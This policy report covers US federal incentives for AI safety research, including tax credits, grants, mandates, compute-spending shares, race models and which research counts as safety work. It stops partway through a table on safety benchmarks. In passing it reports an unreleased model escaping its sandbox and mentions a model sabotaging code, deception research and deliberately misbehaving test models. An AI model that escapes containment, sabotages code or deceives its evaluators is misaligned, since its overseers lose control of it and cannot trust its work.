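# Federal Incentives for AI Safety Research in Companies and Universities

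## What the incentives are for and who would run them

Federal incentives for AI safety research are the ways the United States government pays, or could pay, companies and universities to study how to make artificial intelligence safe. They include grants, prizes, government purchasing and tax relief. Federal agencies already fund university research on AI safety on a small scale. Other incentives are still ideas, and as of December 2026 there is no federal tax credit specifically for AI safety research, though legal scholars and advocacy groups have proposed one.

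AI safety research is work meant to make AI systems reliable, understandable, secure and controllable, or to measure whether they are. For example, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) describes a plan to deliberately train some models to misbehave and then check whether the company's detection methods caught them. Capability research is work meant to make AI systems able to do more. A typical project is a long series of training experiments to find which new ideas still work when a developer scales them up. Such research is expensive. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers and found that each spent only a small share of its research and development computing budget on final training runs, and the rest on the work around them.

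The two kinds of research are often hard to separate, since a model that follows instructions more reliably is also a better product. The most important companies here are the frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

### Why a company may spend too little on safety

Suppose a developer pays for the researchers and chips needed to find a cheap test that shows when a model is hiding something from its evaluators. Once the developer publishes the test, its rivals can use it for free. If the test prevents a serious accident, most of the people it protects will not be the developer's customers. Economists call such benefits to others positive externalities, and they expect companies to spend too little on work that produces them.

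Iskandar Haykel makes this case in *AI Security Tax Incentives*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Haykel adds that developers may also believe safety research slows their products down. In *Racing to Safety*, a 2026 law review article, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel base their argument on harm rather than knowledge. They argue that AI companies keep the rewards of powerful systems while the public bears the gravest risks, such as large-scale misuse or loss of human control.

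Suppose a safety project costs $10 million and is worth $30 million to everyone together, but only $8 million of that reaches the developer. The developer would turn it down, even though its total value is three times its cost. A subsidy of a little over $2 million would change the decision. If the project were instead worth $12 million to the developer, it would go ahead anyway, and the same subsidy would pay for no additional research. The share of subsidised research that would not have happened without the subsidy is called additionality, and much of the argument about tax credits is about how large that share is.

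*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides a growing stock of computing power ("compute") among safety research, capability research and service to paying customers. At any moment, compute given to safety is taken from one of the other two uses. Gan cites a filing in which Anthropic treats its compute as one interchangeable pool and reports that demand for it has historically exceeded supply. A company in that position gives up sales or progress on capabilities, as well as money, when it runs a safety experiment, so a subsidy set as a percentage of its chip bill may be too small to change its decision.

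The underinvestment argument has limits, because companies have their own reasons to invest in safety. Customers leave products that fail, and a bad enough incident can stop a company's work. In August 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it. The company's new safety monitoring added about 20 percent to compute costs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). No subsidy prompted any of this, but a company that monitors its own models protects its own business. The case for public money is stronger for work that benefits others: methods any developer can copy, tests that let outsiders judge a model, and protection against disasters too large for any company to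 pay for.

### What developers spend now

Nobody outside the companies can see their budgets, so every figure is a proxy, and each proxy measures something different.

The most direct number comes from a developer, Anthropic, whose *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) covers how the company divides its compute. According to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in one sample week in July went to safety. The share was about 12 percent within the research that AI systems carried out themselves. Anthropic called both figures conservative because it classified compute as capability when it served safety and capability equally. The company also cautioned that a compute share misses some safety research that depends more on people than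 on chips, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

The 6 percent figure covers one week at one company, which did its own sorting. It is also a share of research compute, which excludes compute used to serve customers. Gan reports that at least 73 percent of one frontier developer's compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, according to its 2026 accounts. If Anthropic's split were similar, 6 percent of research compute would be roughly 4 percent of the total.

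Staff numbers support the same conclusion. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reported in March 2026 that Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, had found 373 people doing safety work among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, a little over 3 percent. The firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Its count included temporary fellows and people in programs that reward outsiders for finding flaws, but it probably missed others whose profiles give little detail about their work. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low, but none would supply a better number. Anthropic said the count of 119 for its own staff left out many people whose daily job is reducing risk. The employee total also includes salespeople and lawyers, so the ratio of safety researchers to capability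 researchers must be higher than 3 percent.

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel estimate that "tens to hundreds of times" more money goes to making AI powerful than to making it safe. Anthropic's 6 percent safety share implies a ratio of about 16 to 1 in research compute, near the bottom of that range, and Anthropic presents itself as the safety-minded developer. Its rivals may well have higher ratios, but they have not published comparable figures.

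An older count of published research comes from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, which classified papers from a database of 260 million scholarly articles. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported in 2024 that safety made up 2 percent of AI research worldwide, and 5 percent of the 172,621 AI papers that American authors published between 2017 and 2021. The Georgetown team used a broad definition of safety that included topics such as bias, and the count leaves out research that companies don't publish. It also predates ChatGPT, so it doesn't show how much safety research is being done now.

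Figures for outside funders are even weaker, with no reliable total for what foundations and federal agencies together spend on AI safety research. Some individual gifts are public. For example, Semafor noted that the Georgetown centre that houses the observatory had received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, a charity backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. But the centre studies technology policy in general, so its income is a poor measure of funding for laboratory work on safety.

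### The 20 percent pledge

The best-known attempt by a company to commit itself to a set level of safety spending began on 5 July 2023, when OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and its head of alignment Jan Leike. The team was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this work.

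Ten months later, in May 2024, Sutskever and Leike resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team, reassigning the remaining staff of about 25. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team, who all said it never received anything close to the promised amount. Its budget came out of OpenAI's ordinary quarterly allocation, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between quarters. The team published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage stopped its more ambitious projects. Leike wrote on leaving that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

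Four employees put the real share at 1 to 2 percent, according to a 2026 New Yorker investigation summarised in Techzine's *OpenAI CEO under fire*. Both accounts rely on unnamed insiders, but they agree with each other and with what Leike said in public.

Even with perfect records, an auditor would have struggled to determine whether OpenAI broke its promise. One of Kahn's sources said that the company never explained how to calculate the 20 percent. The figure could have meant 20 percent in each of four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 to 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. Under the last interpretation, 1 to 2 percent in the first year was on schedule. The base for the percentage was also unclear. OpenAI promised a share of the compute it had secured by July 2023, a fixed amount, while its total kept growing. If the total doubled every year, 5 percent of the 2023 stock would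 be about 0.6 percent of what the company held in the fourth year. In the announcement, OpenAI also dedicated the compute to a research problem and said that many teams would contribute, so it could have counted work done outside the Superalignment team.

A government that pays for safety research, or orders it, faces the same gaps. It has to specify which work counts, what total that work is measured against, over what period, and who checks. Otherwise a company can claim the money or report compliance without changing anything, and the agency in charge has no grounds to object. Some of this is easy to measure. Gan, citing earlier work, notes that compute can be detected and counted, and that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training or running a model. Telling safety work from capability work is much harder. A regulator would have to write down conventions like Anthropic's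 tie-breaking rule, which counts evenly balanced compute as capability work. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor such figures, which would at least end the reliance on its own count.

### The instruments

A tax credit reduces the tax a company owes, so a dollar of credit is worth a dollar. A tax deduction reduces the company's taxable income, so a dollar of deduction is worth 21 cents at the 21 percent federal corporate rate.

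People confuse tax credits with tax exemptions, and the difference is large. Haykel proposes a 25 percent credit and gives the example of an imaginary developer that earns $1 billion and spends $40 million on qualifying research. A credit would cut the company's tax bill by $10 million. But Haykel describes the $10 million as income exempt from tax, which would save the company only $2.1 million. The proposal would cover either 25 percent or about 5 percent of the research spending, depending on which version Congress enacts.

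A grant is money that an agency awards in advance for proposed research, and the recipient normally keeps it even if the research fails. A prize is money that the government pays to whoever meets a goal it has set, so competitors bear the cost of failure. A mandate is a legal duty to do something, such as run a safety test or use a set share of compute for safety, with a penalty for failing to comply. It costs the Treasury little because the company pays.

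### Who would do what

Congress would have to act first on most of these incentives, because only it can change the tax code or appropriate money for grants and prizes. Tax bills and science bills go through different committees, so a tax credit and a university research programme would probably move through Congress separately even if the same members backed both. Haykel's group aimed to include its credit in a budget reconciliation package, a type of tax and spending bill that the Senate can pass by simple majority.

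The Treasury Department would then write the detailed rules for a credit, and its Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would process and audit claims. Neither has much reason to know what counts as good research on AI. Haykel's proposal would let them consult the Federal Trade Commission and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency inside the Commerce Department, on definitions and eligibility.

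Other agencies handle grants. The National Science Foundation (NSF) is a main federal funder of university research in computer science and chooses projects largely through reviews by other scientists. At the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, programme managers set a technical goal and pay companies and universities to reach it. DARPA has also run prize contests, including the desert races for driverless cars in the 2000s.

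The Commerce Department handles measurement through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models and develops ways to measure them. The department called the center the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. One bill now before Congress would also give Commerce power over developers.

### The law in December 2026

The United States has no comprehensive federal statute on AI safety. Three states have passed laws that impose mandates on frontier developers, which the trade publication The Paypers outlined in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report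 critical incidents and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect in 2027 and will require yearly independent audits from 2028. It is the first state law to do so, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

Congress has been trying to write a national version. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. It included federal AI research funding, teacher training and safety rules. As a single bill it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its sponsors split it into smaller bills. Eleven of these cleared the House Science Committee in July, and none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared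 Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

The safety rules became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July. Its duties increase with the size of the developer and include risk-management plans, incident reports and independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Licensed outside bodies called independent verification organisations would carry out the reviews. Under the bill's strongest power, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development or use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

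The main dispute is over whether federal law should override state AI laws. The June draft would override state laws on how developers build models, but not state rules on how people use AI. The override would last three years unless Congress renewed it. Trahan's office told Saxena that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal matters. That would remove the only binding safety rules that are in force or soon will be, in exchange for federal rules that have not yet passed.

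The November 2026 elections changed the prospects for federal AI legislation. Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and took the Senate 56 to 44, while the White House stays Republican. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. Also in November, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write AI bills.

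Obernolte had hoped to combine the pieces of the package for a floor vote in December. When the current Congress ends in early January 2027, any bill that has not become law will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

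## Choosing between subsidies, mandates and penalties

The government can get AI developers to do more safety research by paying for it, requiring it, or charging companies for the harm that results when they neglect it. The charge could be a fine after an accident, a court award to the victims, or a tax on the risky activity.

The project in the earlier example costs $10 million and is worth $8 million to the developer and $22 million to everyone else. Here, the $22 million represents harm the project would prevent. A 25 percent tax credit cuts the developer's cost to $7.5 million, leaving it $0.5 million ahead, and costs taxpayers $2.5 million. A mandate costs taxpayers only the enforcement and leaves the developer $2 million worse off. If the law made the developer pay for the harm, skipping the project would cost it $22 million and doing the project would cost it a net $2 million, so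 it would go ahead without a mandate.

Now suppose the project would prevent only $1 million of harm. Its total benefit is then $9 million, less than its cost, so nobody should do it. The credit still leads the developer to do it, and the order still requires it. Under the charge, the developer correctly skips the project and pays the $1 million. The best argument for penalties is that the government doesn't have to know which projects are worthwhile. It does have to put a price on the harm, which is difficult for AI.

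A mandate requires no such price. It also binds every competitor, so a careful company doesn't lose ground to a careless one. Companies bear the cost, which weighs more on small ones. When OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory safety rules in 2026, The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* pointed out that a well-resourced lab already did everything on OpenAI's list, while a smaller company would have to build a department to comply. Mandatory tests before release also delay every product, including the safe ones.

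Subsidies don't cause delays, and they can support work that penalties can't encourage. Even a company that pays for every accident its models cause gains nothing by giving its rivals a better safety test. The drawback is the cost to the government, which includes paying for research that companies would have done anyway.

### When accidents are small and common

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes what each policy does in a market where one company provides a model and several competing firms use it. Its example is travel agencies whose chatbot might give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

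The model has four steps. First, the provider decides how much to spend on safety training. Second, each agency bargains with the provider over the fee for using the provider's AI model. Third, each agency decides how much extra safety training to do with its own data. Finally, the agencies compete for customers.

Only the agencies bear the cost of accidents, through lost reputation or regulatory penalties. Tsoy's reason is that the provider doesn't fully control how each agency trains and deploys the model. The provider still has some interest in safety, because agencies will pay more for a safer model. An agency's cost for each unit it sells is

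a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

where *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* is how much accidents cost, *k* is the agency's own safety data and *n* is the provider's. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1, because the provider's general data fit any one agency's needs less well than the agency's own. The exponent β sets how quickly accidents fall as data accumulate.

The provider may spend too little on safety because its work helps every agency, while bargaining leaves it with only part of the gain. The agencies would together pay for more, but each negotiates alone. Competition generally leads the agencies themselves to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit, because a safer agency takes customers from its rivals.

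Some numbers make this easier to follow. Suppose there are ten agencies, a unit of safety data costs everyone the same, ρ is one half, and the provider keeps half of what its safety work is worth to the agencies. Suppose also that doubling the data halves the accidents (β is 1) and that each agency wants the equivalent of 8 units. Tsoy's formulas then have the provider supplying about 6 units, which are worth 2.5 to each agency, and each agency adding 5.5 of its own. The cheapest arrangement for the industry would be for the provider to supply 25 units, worth 5 to each agency, and for each agency to add 3. The chatbots are equally safe either way, but the industry spends over a tenth more than it needs to. The same formulas show what different policies would do:

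| Policy | Safety data working for each agency | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 8 units | Provider and agencies |
| Provider must supply at least 16 units | 8 units | Provider and agencies |
| Every agency must reach 10 units | 10 units | Provider and agencies |
| Fines double the cost of each accident | 11.3 units | Provider and agencies |
| Government pays half the agencies' safety costs | 11.3 units | Taxpayers share the cost |
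| Government pays half the provider's safety costs | 8 units | Taxpayers share the cost |

In this example, the fine and the subsidy to agencies produce the same amount of safety but differ in who pays. Fines and strict standards cut the profit from using AI, so some firms may not adopt it, and the provider could even leave the market. Subsidies raise profits but use public money, though Tsoy notes that the government could recover part of a provider subsidy by taxing the companies that benefit.

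Subsidising the provider does not improve safety here, because the agencies cut back as the provider does more. It does remove the waste, since the provider raises its safety work to 25 units. With enough customers, though, the provider does all the safety work, and a subsidy to it then makes the product safer. A frontier developer probably fits this second case, because it has a great many customers, most of whom never retrain the model. That favours subsidising the developer.

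Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risk, which seriously limits its use for this question. It depends on accidents being common enough for customers to notice and on their cost falling on firms that can bargain with the provider. If someone used an AI system to make a biological weapon, most of the victims would never have bought anything from the provider or those firms. Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement, identical agencies, safety training that never makes the AI less useful, and a single provider, which rules out a race between providers.

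### When developers are racing

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, found that some subsidies make a race more dangerous. In their model each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster that hurts everyone. Better performance can also make a system harder to keep safe. They write safety as

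s = A × (safety compute)^α / (performance)^θ

and performance as B × (performance compute)^β, where A and B measure how productive each kind of work is. The number θ measures how much each gain in performance undermines safety. When the developers are alike, cheaper compute for all of them lowers safety if θ is greater than α/β.

Suppose two developers each have a 90 percent chance of avoiding a disaster, or odds of 9 to 1. The chance that neither causes one is 81 percent. A subsidy then leads each to double both its safety compute and its performance compute. If α and β are both one half and θ is 1.5, each developer's odds fall to about 7.6 to 1, and the chance that neither causes a disaster drops to 78 percent. The extra performance makes the systems harder to control, and the extra safety work doesn't fully offset this. With θ at 0.5, the same subsidy raises the chance that neither causes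 a disaster from 81 to 84 percent.

Subsidising only one developer can also raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on the size of the subsidy. A very large subsidy makes disaster unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured company can afford to be careful. A moderate one can push a rival that is falling behind to cut corners. Jensen and colleagues found that this can happen even when the subsidy goes to the company more worried about disasters, since its rival may drop more safety work than the careful company adds. In one set of model runs, one developer was twice as productive as the other and the government halved the price of compute for one or both. Where performance undermined safety most strongly, the best policy was to subsidise neither.

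They computed these results at chosen values and present them as robust observations, not proofs. Nobody has a good measurement of θ for today's frontier models. The subsidy in their model also covers all compute, whereas a safety credit would pay only for safety work. That difference shrinks if the credit pays for work already under way. A developer that spends $40 million on safety anyway and receives $10 million for it can put the $10 million into training a stronger model. A credit that buys little extra research is therefore poor value for money and also starts to look like the general subsidy in this model.

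The number of competitors also matters. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety, and adding firms shifts the industry's resources towards speed. When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative, because a firm that dropped out would give up its chance of winning and still suffer in a catastrophe.

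In this model, extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but they lower the risk only when there are few firms and raise it when the number of firms passes a critical level. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, that the answer may be to limit the number of competitors and then support them. The economists also saw merit in a public AI project that puts safety ahead of speed. A credit generous enough to attract new frontier developers would undermine its own goal of reducing risk.

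Better safety research doesn't necessarily stop a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can pause or advance while safety knowledge catches up with their technology. Both may still race at full speed, even when safety progresses almost as fast as development can. But the research can be worth having anyway. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) simulated three labs that speed up when safety research becomes more productive. The faster race cancelled 26 to 34 percent of the safety gain, so most of it remained.

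### Taxing the risk

Fines and lawsuits work badly for the largest harms. A company worth $1 trillion that causes $10 trillion of damage can pay for at most a tenth of it, and if people lose control of an AI system, there may be no court left to order payment. A tax, by contrast, collects money before any harm occurs.

Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, give three reasons to tax AI: to discourage harmful activity, to compensate people it harms, and to pay for oversight. The last may be the most useful here. They report that Congress provided up to $10 million for CAISI in fiscal year 2026, within at least $55 million for AI research at NIST. A levy of 0.1 percent on $100 billion of spending on AI chips would raise $100 million, ten times CAISI's maximum. They cite the fees that tobacco companies pay towards their own regulation as a precedent. Congress would have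 to reserve the money for oversight, or it could be spent on other things.

Discouraging dangerous research through tax is much harder, because the right rate depends on how much harm each activity adds. Faivre and Cen call the probability and expected harm of an AI catastrophe inherently speculative. A government could instead tax something it can measure, such as electricity or compute. But a compute tax applies equally to safety and capability experiments, and exempting safety experiments would require telling the two apart, which is also a problem for tax credits. Companies may also pay the tax and carry on as before, or move their computing abroad. Higher costs could slow adoption too. Faivre and Cen conclude that taxes should supplement other rules, not replace them.

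A tax does have one political advantage that supporters of credits claim for themselves. Both can go through budget reconciliation.

### Requiring a share of the budget

Some lawmakers want to mandate spending on safety research. KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026) describes the Frontier AI Safety Act, a bill by Democratic state senator Josh Becker. It would require major developers to devote a set percentage of their research to safety, report the investment publicly and submit to independent verification.

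A spending mandate is appealing because a law could define the terms that OpenAI left vague in its 20 percent pledge. Taxpayers would pay only for oversight. Under a 10 percent requirement, a developer would have to spend $1 on safety for every $9 it spent on other research, so its safety budget would grow with the rest.

But a spending rule measures effort, and a company can meet it with weak projects or by relabelling old ones. A developer that spends $1 billion on research and reports 6 percent of that as safety spending would need another $40 million to reach 10 percent, and it might find much of that by reclassifying reliability work it already does for customers. The rule also favours expensive safety research, since a clever method that needs little compute counts for less.

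The effect also depends on how the company spends the rest of its budget. Gan simulated a rule that raises every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of compute. In the simulation, labs respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 53.6 percent. If the rule also sets a common limit on capability research, the chance falls to 4.1 percent.

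Gan's figures are illustrations, built on a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The labs' response also looks exaggerated, because safety and research together now use all the compute and leave none for customers. This can happen only because Gan's simulation leaves out customer income when the labs decide how to divide their compute. A real developer needs that revenue, so it would probably speed up by less. Even so, the simulation supports the modest conclusion that a required safety share lowers the risk, but by less than the size of the share suggests.

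### The political case for rewards

In *Catalytic Regulation*, Yonathan Arbel (2026) argues for rewards partly because Congress is more likely to pass them. Arbel argues that officials who see AI as a contest with China will resist mandates, while tax credits and purchasing preferences impose no compliance costs, do not slow companies down, and do not require senators to argue for restricting American companies.

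By September 2026, five months after Arbel wrote this, senators of both parties were negotiating a "duty of care" for AI developers, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). It would let the commerce secretary send in government auditors and ask companies to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. But President Trump suggested that existing powers were enough, so he was unlikely to sign it.

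Industry is less united against mandates than Arbel implied. Anthropic has drafted its own bill, described in Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. The bill would require developers to test their models, publish the findings and give independent evaluators access. The government could block a release that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage.

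CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), which compares state and international rules, found that the strictest state bills have failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do have become law. So some mandates can pass, but they are the ones that change companies' behaviour least. The claim that rewards are easier to pass is still a prediction, because Congress has not yet passed either kind of measure.

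Arbel's stronger argument is that rewards help make later rules possible. Regulators can't require a safety method that nobody has invented, and scores on many current safety tests rise simply because models become more capable. Subsidised research could produce better tests. If careful developers adopt a practice, courts could also treat it as the standard of reasonable care and hold others negligent for ignoring it.

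Arbel's main example is Volvo, which made the three-point seat belt standard in 1959 and let competitors copy it. American law required belts in new cars nine years later, and wearing them took decades to become normal. The history supports Arbel on where the invention came from. It also suggests that an invention can spread slowly without a law requiring it, and that rewarding research does little to get the results used.

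### Whether rich companies need the money

Arbel argues that a tax credit could shift spending toward safety research even though frontier developers are among the best-funded companies in the world. The precedent is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a tax credit for work on rare diseases. Those companies also had money, but in Arbel's view the credit changed how they spent additional money, and a safety credit could do the same when a research director assigns engineers or chips. The Act also offered seven years of exclusive sales, however, so the credit was not the only incentive.

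The argument is sound in principle, but its importance depends on the size of the credit. Suppose chip time costs a developer $2 million and would earn $5 million from customers. If the developer uses that time for safety research instead, a 25 percent credit returns $0.5 million, a tenth of the sales it gives up. This might change a close decision, but it won't persuade managers to fund a project they see as a distraction. A credit should work better for salaries and outside contracts, where the main cost is direct spending rather than lost sales.

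Arbel also doubts that companies would cheat, since they already invest heavily in capabilities and risk embarrassment if caught. But a company could cheat simply by describing an existing reliability project as safety research and collecting 25 cents for each dollar spent on it.

### Whether rewards displace rules

Incentives might foreclose mandates or penalties, although Arbel says they "foreclose nothing". After passing a safety credit, Congress can tell voters it has acted, and the companies that receive the money can argue that cooperation is working. A later bill could also trade a safety credit for the override of state laws proposed in the Great American AI Act draft, and that override would probably block a California spending mandate.

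A voluntary agreement offers a partial test. On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Gan analyses. They promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, with no penalties. The accord leaves legislation for later and states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Anthropic was still promoting its mandatory bill in October, so signing the accord didn't end its support for binding rules. This evidence is thin because it covers one company over a few weeks, and the accord provided no public money that a recipient might want to protect.

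The risk of displacement seems greatest when lawmakers trade one measure for the other, and smaller when they pass a credit by itself. If both are in place, a credit for research that the law already requires leads to no additional research. If a state required developers to spend 10 percent of their research budgets on safety and a federal credit covered 25 percent of all safety spending, a company with a $1 billion research budget would collect $25 million for spending that the state already required. Congress could avoid this by paying only for spending above the required level.

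## Deciding which research counts as safety research

A company that claims a tax credit decides for itself which of its projects qualify, and the IRS checks some of those decisions later. An agency that awards a grant reads the proposal before it pays. The legal definition of safety research therefore matters most for a credit, although grants and spending mandates need one too.

Safety research is hard to define because it overlaps with capabilities research. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) acknowledge in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that there is "no clear boundary between safety and capabilities research".

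### The test in the existing research credit

Congress already subsidises corporate research through section 41 of the tax code. The IRS tells its auditors that a project must pass four tests. The Treasury regulation, in eCFR's *Qualified research for expenditures paid or incurred in taxable years*, the government's online text of federal rules, supplies most of the details:

1. **Section 174 test.** The costs must count as research expenses under section 174, another part of the code.
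2. **Technological information test.** The research must aim to remove uncertainty about whether or how the company can make something, or about the right design. It must rely on engineering, computer science, or the physical or biological sciences.
3. **Business component test.** The company must intend to use the results in a new or improved product, process, program or technique that it sells or uses in its own business.
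4. **Process of experimentation test.** At least 80 percent of the research activity must belong to a process of evaluating alternatives, for example by simulation or systematic trial and error. The goal must be better function, performance, reliability or quality.

The four tests for the federal research tax credit don't consider danger to the public, so they don't separate safety research from other research. Suppose one team trains a model to write longer programs, and another builds a monitor that catches the model sabotaging the programs it writes. Spending by both teams earns the same credit because each team is unsure which method will work, compares several, relies on computer science and improves a product.

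Some safety research has a weaker claim to federal incentives than capability research does. For example, a team that studies how deception arises in a model the company will never release has no obvious product, so it would have to argue that its findings are a technique for training later models.

The research doesn't have to be new to the field either. In January 2001, the government issued rules with a "discovery test", which limited the credit to research that advanced knowledge in its field. Within the year, the IRS proposed dropping the test, according to Tax Notes' *IRS Issues Proposed Research Credit Regs* (2001), and it kept most of that proposal in its final rules of 2004. Five developers could therefore each claim the credit for working out the same safety method. That is wasteful if the aim is new knowledge, but less so if each has to adapt the method to its own model.

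Research can qualify even if the law requires it. In one of the regulation's examples, a carmaker's redesign of a hood to meet federal fuel economy rules qualifies. A safety credit that copied this definition could therefore cover research that state law requires.

### The eight areas in the ARI proposal

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the group behind Haykel's proposal, tried to separate safety research from other research by listing eight areas in its memo, *AI Security Tax Incentive*. In March 2025, ARI began pressing Republicans to adopt the plan, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025).

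| Area | What the memo includes | Ordinary work that could fit |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Interpretability and explainability | Little |
| AI security | Protection against adversarial attacks and unauthorised access | Routine company cybersecurity |
| Data privacy | Privacy-preserving methods | Work to comply with privacy law |
| Bias and fairness | Finding and reducing discriminatory outcomes | Product testing for business customers |
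| AI governance | Oversight frameworks and risk management | Legal and compliance work |
| AI safety | Robustness and fail-safe mechanisms | Fixing product errors |
| AI alignment | Making AI systems align with human values | Training a chatbot to please customers |
| Human-AI collaboration | Effective ways for people and AI to interact | Designing an app |

Transparency is the most narrowly defined area. It covers research into how a model reaches its answers, which most customers never see. But Delaney and colleagues point out that a developer that understands its models better can design more useful ones. The security area is fairly narrow where it concerns attacks on models, but "unauthorised access" could include any company's password system. Data privacy is a clear topic, though much of it has little to do with the dangers of frontier models. A large part of a developer's product budget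 could qualify under the last three areas in the table.

Small changes in wording can change which research qualifies. The memo's fairness area concerns discriminatory outcomes, but Haykel describes it as ensuring that all users enjoy comparable benefits. A developer that made its chatbot work as well in Spanish as in English would have a good claim under Haykel's version but a poor one under the memo's.

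The list also omits testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon. A company could probably claim this work as risk management, but it should have its own entry. If Congress applied the four tests as well as the list, much governance work would not qualify, because writing an oversight policy doesn't rely on science or engineering.

### Training from human feedback

The alignment area is probably the most expensive loophole, because it covers a method that helped turn language models into products. Researchers first developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as a safety technique. People judge a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they rate highly. Without this training, a language model predicts the next piece of text, so it may follow a question with more questions instead of trying to answer it.

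Delaney and colleagues say reinforcement learning from human feedback makes chatbots less likely to insult people or give advice on crimes, but they think its largest benefit to companies is making the chatbots more useful. Of the 80 company safety papers they counted, 31 were about improving human feedback, the largest category.

Suppose a developer spends $200 million a year on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), of which $20 million teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests. A 25 percent credit would give the developer $50 million if it covered all alignment spending, but $5 million if it covered only the refusal work. A rule that excluded anything useful to customers would be too narrow, since it would have shut out RLHF when it was still an experimental safety idea.

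### What safety scores measure

The government could try to avoid arguments over what counts as safety research by paying for results, such as higher scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such scores measure anything other than a model's general ability.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and combined them into one capability score per model, using the weighting that best captured the differences between models (the first principal component). This score accounted for about 71 percent of the variation. They then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100 percent means that the two rankings are identical, zero means that they are unrelated, and a negative figure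 means that more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

| Safety benchmark | What a high score reflects | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising stronger AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that people prefer | 78.7% |
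| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
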